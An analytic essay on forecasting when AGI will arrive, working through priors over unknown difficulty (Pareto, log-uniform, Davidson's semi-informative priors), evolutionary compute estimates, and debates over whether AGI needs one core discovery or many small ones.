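Lean can check general proofs, but writing a proof in Lean may take much more work than finding the argument. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep result that nobody had written in Lean. An AI system with a fixed budget could therefore find the right idea but fail a test that requires a Lean proof.

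Without an automatic check, people have to judge each attempt. For the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematical results, thirty experts reviewed 39 solutions, with two or three experts on each. At that rate, FunSearch's million candidates would have needed at least two million reviews.

Physical inventions are usually even harder to test. At $10 million per prototype, as in Nelson's fighter aircraft example, a search through 1,000 candidates would cost $10 billion. Engineers can simulate many designs first, but the search may then find designs that perform well only because of the simulation's errors. The same difficulty would apply to a search for an AGI design if small, cheap tests did not predict how well a design works at full scale.

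## Forecasts that start from an unknown difficulty

Nobody can measure the success density for AGI the way Keefe and Szostak did for proteins, by testing random designs. Instead of estimating *p*, some forecasters therefore estimate how much research the problem will take in total. They start with a prior (a belief held before seeing the evidence) that reflects their ignorance of that total, then work out how the failures so far should change it.

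Owen Cotton-Barratt set out this approach in 2014 in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, researchers solve a problem as soon as their total input, in money, researcher-years or some other resource, reaches its difficulty *D*. The model leaves out luck, which he expects to make little difference. That expectation is reasonable only if the uncertainty about *D* is very large, because in the basic model luck alone makes the longest of the middle 90 per cent of waits nearly 60 times the shortest.

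### A Pareto distribution over the wait

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen (2013) considered a forecaster who knows almost nothing. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they predict when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compare this to predicting when an aircraft will start to taxi, not when it will take off.

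A forecaster with no idea of a problem's scale should hold the same beliefs whether they measure time in months or in decades. Only a power law, here a Pareto distribution with exponent *α*, meets this condition. If a problem has already gone unsolved for *z* years, the chance that it stays unsolved for more than *x* years in total is (*z*/*x*)^*α*.

AI research began in earnest at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2013 it had lasted 57 years. If *α* is 1, there was an even chance in 2013 of waiting at least another 57 years. The wait for the next record in a search for better designs follows the same pattern. The chance of success within ten years was 10/67, or 15 per cent. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put that chance below 1 per cent. Fallenstein and Mennen conclude that people should put much more emphasis on short-term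 strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median.

The result depends on *α*, which we can't determine just from not knowing how difficult the problem is. The chance of success within ten years is 8 per cent if *α* is 0.5 and 28 per cent if it is 2. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating *α* from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

### Equal chances for each doubling

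Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each doubling of *D* within a range. The forecaster chooses the smallest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the largest, *y*. A total input of *z* is then enough with probability ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*).

If researchers have already spent *z* without success, the forecaster rules out every difficulty below *z* and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The chance that the next doubling of total resources succeeds is ln 2/ln(*y*/*z*). If *y* is 1,000 times *z*, the chance is 0.69/6.91, or 10 per cent. If that doubling fails, *y* is 500 times the new total, and the next doubling has an 11 per cent chance.

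The table compares this prior with two Pareto distributions. It shows the chance of success under each by the time total resources reach a given multiple of today's total.

| Total resources | Log-uniform, three orders of magnitude left | Pareto, *α* = 0.15 | Pareto, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 times | 33% | 29% | 90% |
| 100 times | 67% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 65% | 99.9% |

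The log-uniform prior and the Pareto distribution with the lower *α* give similar forecasts for the near future but differ at the far end. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so failure never raises the chance of success in the next doubling. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to judge an upper limit than to choose *α*.

In both models, the chance of success from one more unit of resources is roughly proportional to 1/*z*, so proportional growth matters more than the sum spent. A field that has worked at a constant rate for 60 years needs another 60 to double its total input, while a field whose effort has long grown continuously at 30 per cent a year doubles its total every 2.3 years. With three orders of magnitude left, each field has a 10 per cent chance of success while its total doubles.

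Cotton-Barratt intends the prior for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*, so the range from *x* to *y* must span at least 3.3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster's beliefs would probably form a smooth hump, but in his example the flat approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

Partial knowledge can make the approximation worse. If a project includes a routine part that costs 1,000 units, *D* can't be lower than 1,000 and may well lie just above it. If a slow but certain method costs 100,000 units, *D* has a large chance of being exactly 100,000. The prior also gives the next $100 spent on nuclear fusion some chance of success, although anyone familiar with the field knows it won't be enough.

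The calculation also assumes that the problem is solvable. If it may not be, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the result by the current probability that it is. Suppose a forecaster initially gave a problem a 50 per cent chance of being solvable and spread its possible difficulty over six orders of magnitude, and researchers have now covered three without success. Half of the solvable cases would already have been solved, so the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen to one in three. The next doubling therefore has a 3.3 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent.

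### Logarithmic returns across a field

A similar pattern can appear in the results of a whole field. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers fields with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a field has ten problems of difficulty 1, ten of difficulty 10 and ten of difficulty 100. Solving the three groups takes 10, 100 and 1,000 units of spending respectively. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each roughly tenfold increase in total spending brings the same benefit. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

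This example assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern if they choose problems by the ratio of benefit to cost, or if they know nothing and work on all of them equally. In one simulation where effort is spread equally, a field has 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total spending rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the benefit of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, less than the factor of 2 expected from logarithmic returns, because the remaining effort goes to fewer and fewer problems. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions.

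A wide spread of difficulties also produces the power laws in repeated sampling, but those are averages over many problems. A single problem has only one difficulty, so for AGI, logarithmic returns describe the forecaster's uncertainty, and the actual result would still be a jump from failure to success. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model when one discovery is worth far more than the next, which may be true of AGI.

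### Laplace's rule

Another approach keeps the basic model's attempts but treats *p* as unknown. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Under the same assumptions, the expected chance that an attempt succeeds after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2).

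Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to AGI. It treats each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial, 64 in all, so the next year has a 1/66 chance of success. The chance that AGI does not arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This cancels to 65/81, or about 80 per cent, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20 per cent.

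Davidson rejects this figure because the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The ten-year chance also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial, rising to 99 per cent if a trial lasts a month and falling to 83 per cent if it lasts two years. A Pareto distribution with an *α* of 1 also makes early success too likely, since after one year of failure it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the next.

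### Choosing the first trial

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds, 1/*X*. He expresses the strength of this belief as a number of "virtual successes", imagined successes from before the search began. With one virtual success, the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen *X* trials, of which one succeeded. After *n* real failures, the next trial's chance of success is 1/(*X* + *n*).

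The chance that this trial fails is (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*), and if it does, the chance that the following one fails is (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1). Multiplying *m* of these fractions together leaves (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is therefore

*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *X* = 2, this formula is Laplace's rule. With *X* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

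| Chance that the first year succeeds | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures since 1956 greatly reduce an optimist's forecast for AGI but hardly affect that of a sceptic, who expected them. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a forecast much below 5 per cent. Anyone who gives a lower figure on this model must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

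He bases his choice of 1/300 on comparisons with other kinds of discovery. Among 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, the median time was 75 years. Allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he arrives at a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. He sets an upper limit of 1/130 from the rarity of technologies that transform work and society. He bases another upper limit, of about 1/100, on the number of such technologies that scientists are trying to build, because a higher chance for each would imply implausibly many successes.

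Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's guide to the framework, describes the choice of comparisons as one of the framework's most important parts. The other settings matter less. With *X* at 300, raising the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 10 increases the forecast only from 3.6 to 5.1 per cent.

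The starting date also has little effect if each year counts in proportion to its technological progress. A forecaster might start from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate work since then. Because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, the years before 1956 then add only 139 trials, and the forecast is 3.1 per cent. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would lower the forecast to 0.2 per cent.

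### Why growth in investment matters

So far, a year of research by ten people has counted the same as a year by ten thousand. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 per cent rise in the total researcher-years to date. Each doubling of the total contains about 70 trials, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. If the total grows by a constant percentage, the field makes the same number of trials every year, and faster growth means more trials per year.

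He derives this definition from a standard model of growth. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *R* the total researcher-years so far. If *A* rises at the rate *δLA*^*φ*, with *φ* below 1, then *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1−*φ*)). Each 1 per cent rise in *R* therefore raises *A* by the same percentage each time. Davidson assumes that each such rise in *A* is equally likely to produce AGI. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth would concentrate the probability around one period, which he thinks is too confident for a problem of unknown difficulty.

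To connect these trials with his estimate of 1/300 a year, he assumes that research in a typical field grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the US average since 1930. AI research papers had been growing at about 11 per cent, so one year of AI research counts as 2.5 typical years of trials. The field had therefore failed for the equivalent of 159 typical years by 2020 and would add 40 more by 2036. With these values for *n* and *m*, the formula gives 40/498, or 8 per cent.

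Growth of 11 per cent thus nearly doubles the forecast of 4.2 per cent. The increase is less than 2.5-fold because the same growth before 2020 also adds to the past failures. If the number of researchers had stopped growing in 2020, the next 16 years would contain only 23 typical years of trials, and the forecast would be just under 5 per cent.

Computation grows faster still. Here a trial is a 1 per cent rise in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson starts with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Over that period, spending rose from $1 to $4.6 million and the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude, so the amount of computation doubled about 59 times.

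Doubling computation probably achieves less than doubling all past research. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore counts five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research, so each doubling of computation is worth about 3.3 typical years.

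For 2036 he assumes that computation will be 100 times cheaper and that the most expensive training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. These assumptions imply 11 or 21 further doublings. The formula then gives 7 or 12 per cent, so a thousandfold increase in the final budget less than doubles the forecast.

Davidson also tries a log-uniform prior over the computation AGI requires. It runs from 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, to 10⁴¹, a rough estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. He assigns a 20 per cent chance to AGI needing more than that, which leaves 4 per cent for each of the 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had already passed about two and a half of them. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15 per cent with the smaller budget and almost 30 per cent with the larger one. Davidson averages this approach with three others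 to get his central estimate of 15 per cent for trials defined by computation.

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall forecast of AGI by 2036 is 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18. He starts with equal weight on each definition of a trial and a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of the versions in which AGI by 2020 was most likely. The same inputs give a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

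### Does the chance stay constant?

The framework assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, which is false for the early years. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because it depends on discoveries that came later. Two of the work's academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, prompted Davidson to discuss this at length.

He tests the assumption with models in which AGI requires several independent parts. To isolate the effect, he keeps the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25 per cent. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent with one part to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. If researchers must instead complete ten steps in order, the annual chance of success is very low at first, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

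These results are similar because the models assume only that at least one part is missing. A forecaster who knows that several are missing should be much less optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, one missing part has a 20 per cent chance of being completed by 2036. If two independent parts are missing, the chance of completing both is 4 per cent, and for three it is 0.8 per cent. But successes are rarely independent, since a method that solves one part often helps with the next.

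Davidson's more general reply is that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total input AGI needs. Forecasters can judge that distribution directly, even if they don't believe in the trials. With one virtual success, the chance that success first comes at trial *n* is roughly *X*/(*X* + *n*)². This chance declines slowly as *n* grows, so a very long wait remains quite likely. He argues that any other reasonable distribution with the same starting chance, response to failure and growth in inputs would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. If the chance per year were known to be exactly 1/300, for instance, the forecast would be 5.2 per cent instead of 4.2.

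This reply works for smooth distributions without an upper limit. Davidson acknowledges that a forecaster who is confident of an upper limit needs a different reply. Under a log-uniform prior, which has such a limit, failure makes each remaining doubling more likely to succeed, while in his framework it makes each less likely. In his calculations for computation, the log-uniform forecast is about twice as high as the main formula's. Whether an upper limit exists is therefore a substantive question about AI, which the forecaster can't settle by assuming ignorance.

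### Impossible problems and visible progress

Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible lowers the forecast only modestly, unless the forecaster began as an optimist. An optimist expected quick success, so has more reason to conclude from its absence that the goal is out of reach. Suppose the initial chance of impossibility is 20 per cent. With *X* at 300, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance to 23 per cent, and allowing for it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent. With *X* at 10, the optimist's case, the failures raise the chance to 67 per cent, and the forecast falls from 18 to 5.9 per cent.

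More seriously, the framework ignores what the failed attempts achieved. A system that almost met the definition of AGI would count as a failure, just like one that could barely play draughts. Davidson leaves out such evidence deliberately. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual figures for research inputs and the news that AGI did not yet exist. He intends that person's belief as a starting point, to be revised using other evidence.

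In 2021 the missing evidence mostly made AGI in the next few years less likely, because AI systems were still far from human performance in many areas. Davidson suggests allowing for this by counting those years as failures in advance. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Fallenstein and Mennen avoid some of the problem by forecasting when the path to AGI will become clear, since that may happen with less warning than AGI itself.

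Visible progress can also raise a forecast. A forecaster in 2026 can take into account GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture open since 1931, which the person in isolation would never have heard about. Davidson says the framework isn't useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. For AGI, they would need a measure that predicts when AI will do virtually every cognitive task, and progress on particular tests may not provide one.

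### Projected and actual spending

Davidson's lower assumption about spending soon proved too low. It was that the cost of a training run would reach $100 million by 2036, but in April 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. For his overall forecast, Davidson assumed $1 billion by 2036. Steady growth to that level from GPT-3's $4.6 million would have reached $100 million in 2029. Steady growth to his higher assumption, $100 billion by 2036, would have reached $100 million in 2025, so spending at first outpaced even that assumption.

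Faster spending brings trials forward, which raises the chance of an early discovery, but if those trials fail, they lower the forecast for the years that remain. Suppose the largest training run by the end of 2026 costs $1 billion, the price of computation has fallen at the rate Davidson expected, and no system yet meets his definition of AGI. AI development would then have failed for about 227 typical years, compared with 193 in 2020. If spending reaches $100 billion by 2036, the formula gives a 6 per cent chance of AGI in the remaining ten years, half the 12 per cent it gave in 2020 for the same budget. If spending stays at $1 billion and only the price of computation falls, the chance is 2.5 per cent.

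The forecast therefore depends more on how much spending can still grow than on how high it already is. The rise from $1 billion to $100 billion would be a hundredfold increase in ten years. Another hundredfold increase would bring the cost of a single training run to $10 trillion.

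## Forecasts from the size of the search for an AI design

Evolution is the only search known to have found a design for human-level intelligence. If we knew how much computation it took, we would have a rough upper limit on the difficulty of AGI, because engineers should need no more than an undirected process did. Forecasters have estimated this limit and asked how many designs researchers would have the resources to try. But these calculations matter less if AGI comes from many small improvements instead of one decisive design.

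### Evolution as a completed search

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that evolution used about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the upper bound of Davidson's log-uniform prior. She multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared by the computation that all nervous systems perform at any one moment. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

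| Quantity | Cotra's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Animals alive at any one time | 10²¹ |
| Computation per animal | 10⁴ FLOP per second |
| Total | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra's figure for each animal is her guess for a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about as much computation as seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Humans were far rarer for most of our history, so she assumes that our average ancestor had a nervous system about as small as a nematode's.

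Sempere objects that the calculation counts only neurons. Neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so a simulation of evolution also needs an environment. He estimates that the computer game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second to run, 50 million times as much as one simulated nematode. If 50 million nematodes shared each environment, the environments would only double the total. If every nematode needed its own, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

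Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, doubt that a realistic world is the best place to evolve intelligence, since engineers could design simpler tests that select for reasoning directly. For the neurons alone, they assume 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. Simulating one neuron takes between one and ten billion FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail, so the total lies between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. (The lower end of their published range is a thousand times smaller than these inputs imply.)

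Engineers could avoid much of this computation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its power goes to traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. They say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast, which also used several lower estimates based on the brain. Holden Karnofsky's essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends her method for that limited purpose.

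### The distance from current training runs

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, reviews Cotra's forecast using figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. They show the computation used in leading training runs growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, still 14 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹.

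Each year, better algorithms have also tripled what a FLOP can achieve. Together these trends increase *effective computation*, the amount the old algorithms would have needed for the same result, 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold, mainly because she put algorithmic progress at 30 per cent a year instead of 200. Starting from GPT-3, effective computation would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2052 at her rate and in about 2037 at the faster rate.

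The earlier date depends on actual computation growing another millionfold after 2026. It also assumes that improvements in training language models would reduce the computation needed for a search like evolution's by the same factor, which nobody has shown.

An upper limit can also affect forecasts for much smaller amounts of computation. If a forecaster spreads their belief evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, each order of magnitude gets about 6 per cent. Critics of this step reply that the limit applies only to a brute-force repeat of evolution, which has almost no chance of working with a billionth of the computation. Neural networks might stop improving with size well before they reach AGI, and the limit for evolution doesn't help predict where. Defenders answer that a slow method at least shows that a problem is solvable, and that computer scientists often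 find methods many orders of magnitude faster than the first one. I think this is a good reason to leave some probability at every level, but not to make the levels equally likely.

### Planets where evolution failed

Cotra's estimate is an upper limit only if evolution would probably produce human-level intelligence again with the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that such intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We may therefore learn as little about the odds from our own existence as from a history of invention that leaves out the failures.

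In the basic model, the history of one planet is a single attempt that takes 10⁴¹ FLOP. If one planet in a thousand succeeds, a success takes 10⁴⁴ FLOP on average. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, the estimate provides no useful limit on the compute needed.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist or a thousand, each in a separate numbered room. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist, so you give the two cases equal odds before you learn your room number. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that you should favour theories in which more observers exist, which makes a thousand people 100 times as likely as ten.

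Applied to evolution, the second assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may find this objectionable. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

Under the first assumption alone, our existence doesn't tell us how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence, so we need evidence that observers wouldn't necessarily see. Shulman and Bostrom find some in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary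 luck to get from the wormlike ancestor to animals as intelligent as these.

Evolution may still have needed luck to produce human intelligence, either before or after it reached the level of a crow or an octopus. In slides on the subject, Shulman says that the step from there to a human could be the hard one, or that the ancestor's brain could have been unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems like ours have a single origin, so we can't tell how rare that was. The first human-level species may prevent others from evolving, so the lack of a second isn't strong evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve.

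Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve. A forecaster should therefore assign some probability to a requirement above 10⁴¹ FLOP, as Davidson did with his 20 per cent.

### Many small designs or a few large ones

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient and mysterious things even where a simple, inefficient design would work almost as well. Early aircraft designers, for example, needed an engine with enough power for its weight, but they didn't need to understand how birds stay up for so long without flapping.

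Kokotajlo offers weak evidence for a much lower reference point than evolution, the computation that one human brain performs in a lifetime. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. AI companies have since used more than that without building AGI, so computation on this scale isn't enough by itself. But they could also use extra computation to search for whatever is missing.

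With a fixed amount of compute, such a search can try either many small models or a few large ones. The table shows the options for 10³⁰ FLOP and, for each, how common working designs would have to be for random search to have an even chance of finding one.

| FLOP per design | Designs tried | Success density needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
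| 10²⁹ | 10 | 1 in 15 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 | 1 in 2 |

When success is unlikely, the chance of finding a working design is roughly the number of designs tried times the fraction of designs that work. Making each model ten times larger cuts the number of designs tried to a tenth, so it improves the odds only if working designs are more than ten times as common at the larger size.

Sceptics say it is contradictory to count the same computation twice. The brain comparison is meant to show that a model with 10²⁴ FLOP could be enough. If researchers have only 10²⁴ FLOP and use it to test a billion designs, each gets 10¹⁵ FLOP, the work of one brain for one second. Those who expect a short search accept this but reply that budgets will keep growing. With 10²⁷ FLOP, researchers could give each of a thousand designs a human lifetime of computation.

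People disagree about whether a thousand tries are enough to find an AI design. Sceptics compare the task to having a thousand attempts at building self-replicating robots a few nanometres across, with a perfect 3D printer but no good idea of how to begin. They think so few attempts could succeed only if larger models had already removed the need for most of the missing insight. Their opponents agree, but think larger models may well have this effect, because they expect little insight to be missing.

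Suppose the missing ingredient consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and a design works only if all ten are right. There are 1,024 combinations, so a thousand tries without repeats would almost certainly find the right one. With 20 choices, a thousand tries would have about a one in a thousand chance. If researchers could recognise the right combination in models a thousandth of the size, the same budget would pay for a million tries and the chance would rise to 95 per cent. The size of the search therefore depends heavily on whether results in small models predict results in large ones.

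One candidate for the missing ingredient is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers it a major bottleneck that researchers won't remove within a few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

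None of them estimates how many designs researchers would have to try. Other forecasts also omit this number. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a 60 per cent chance that researchers will invent the necessary algorithms by 2043, but marks this estimate "hard to say".

### Why near misses matter

A larger search can also find AGI unexpectedly. Suppose one company spends $100 million on a random search through neural network architectures and another spends $1 billion on the same kind of search, with models of the same size. The second company tries ten times as many designs, so it has at most ten times the chance of finding AGI. If the first company's chance is 1 per cent, the second's is 9.6 per cent.

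Whether success would come suddenly depends on how many designs almost work. If these near misses are ten times as common as AGI designs, a random search finds ten of them on average before its first AGI design. If they are a thousand times as common, even the company with a 1 per cent chance of finding AGI can expect to find about ten.

People who expect gradual progress think near misses are very common. Suppose an architecture has a thousand settings with ten options each, and one combination is best. A random attempt has a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of finding it, but 9,000 other combinations differ from it in a single setting and about 40 million differ in two. If most of these work fairly well, a search will find one long before it finds the best.

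The opposing argument is that the public may see no intermediate product before AGI, because real searches aren't random. They start from promising designs and improve them, so a near miss may lead straight to AGI within the same project. The reply is that a near miss is easier to find than AGI, so a cheaper search would already have found it. I think this reply works if budgets rise gradually and several companies are searching, but not if one company suddenly spends far more than anyone before it.

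The larger budget could also pay for bigger models instead of more designs. That could produce a jump if intelligence rose sharply at a certain size, but a tenfold increase in size has not usually turned a useless AI system into an excellent one.

If budgets rise gradually, a discovery will therefore be sudden only if working designs are rare and near misses are useless, like a key with one wrong notch. This could be true of AI, since a system that makes a small error at every step of a long project may be worth little until the errors become rare enough. But language models have been useful for many purposes while falling far short of AGI, so at least this path has had many valuable near misses.

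### A core discovery or many small ones

Some researchers believe that AGI depends on a single discovery that language models lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a small team building a system that uses little computation and advances by improving itself. The system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, far beyond human ability, in days, weeks or months.

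Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, largely shares this expectation, though he thinks the jump could happen without self-improvement. He expects researchers to find a “simple(ish) core of intelligence”, and cites the brain as evidence that one exists. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a roughly uniform learning algorithm across about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

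Byrnes thinks that a single consumer graphics chip could train such a system to human level. Once the new method achieves anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to need at most another 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI, puts the research needed to cross the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he isn't confident.

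The brain is good evidence that a general design exists, but weaker evidence that researchers will find one soon. Even a short design can be hard to find, since 100 yes-or-no choices allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to the objection that someone would already have found the core if it existed. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, has long carried a $1 million prize, yet its proof might turn out to be simple.

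He concedes that technologies with large potential profits rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea, but companies have spent far more looking for better AI than anyone spent looking for better suitcases.

The economist Robin Hanson instead expects AI to advance through many small discoveries. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in a debate later published as a book. Their disagreement affects how precisely anyone can predict when AGI will arrive, even if both sides expect the same average wait.

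Suppose the average wait is ten years. If AGI needs one discovery with a constant hazard, the middle 90 per cent of waits run from six months to 30 years. If it needs a hundred discoveries in sequence, each taking a tenth of a year on average, they run from 8.4 to 11.7 years. Forecasters could also count the remaining steps in the second case, whereas in the first they would learn almost nothing before the discovery except that it had not happened yet.

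### The 2026 dispute over new paradigms

The same disagreement extends to whether language models can become AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls them “not a viable path” to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He expects the first AGI to use some other form of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). The psychologist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

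In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the conclusion, often drawn from such views, that AGI must be far away. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind language models, in 2017, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of similar importance. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which suggests a wait of 16 years for an advance as important as that. He puts the chance of an advance like the transformer within three years at 25 per cent, and gives the same chance of one like deep learning within five years.

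These figures come from the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, described earlier, which gives a 25 per cent chance of success by the time the total wait is a third longer than it is now. The rule is very rough. On Alexander's list of landmarks, modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait another nine years but would have waited 34. The rule did give a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long.

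Under the record model, the chance of a new paradigm depends on all the attempts since the field began, not on the time since the last success. The chance reaches 25 per cent once total effort has grown by a third. With constant effort since 1956, that would take 23 years. If research keeps growing by 11 per cent a year, it takes about 2.8 years, which is about as soon as Alexander says. His estimate is therefore plausible if growth continues, but it is the chance of a major advance, which may not be the one that AGI needs.

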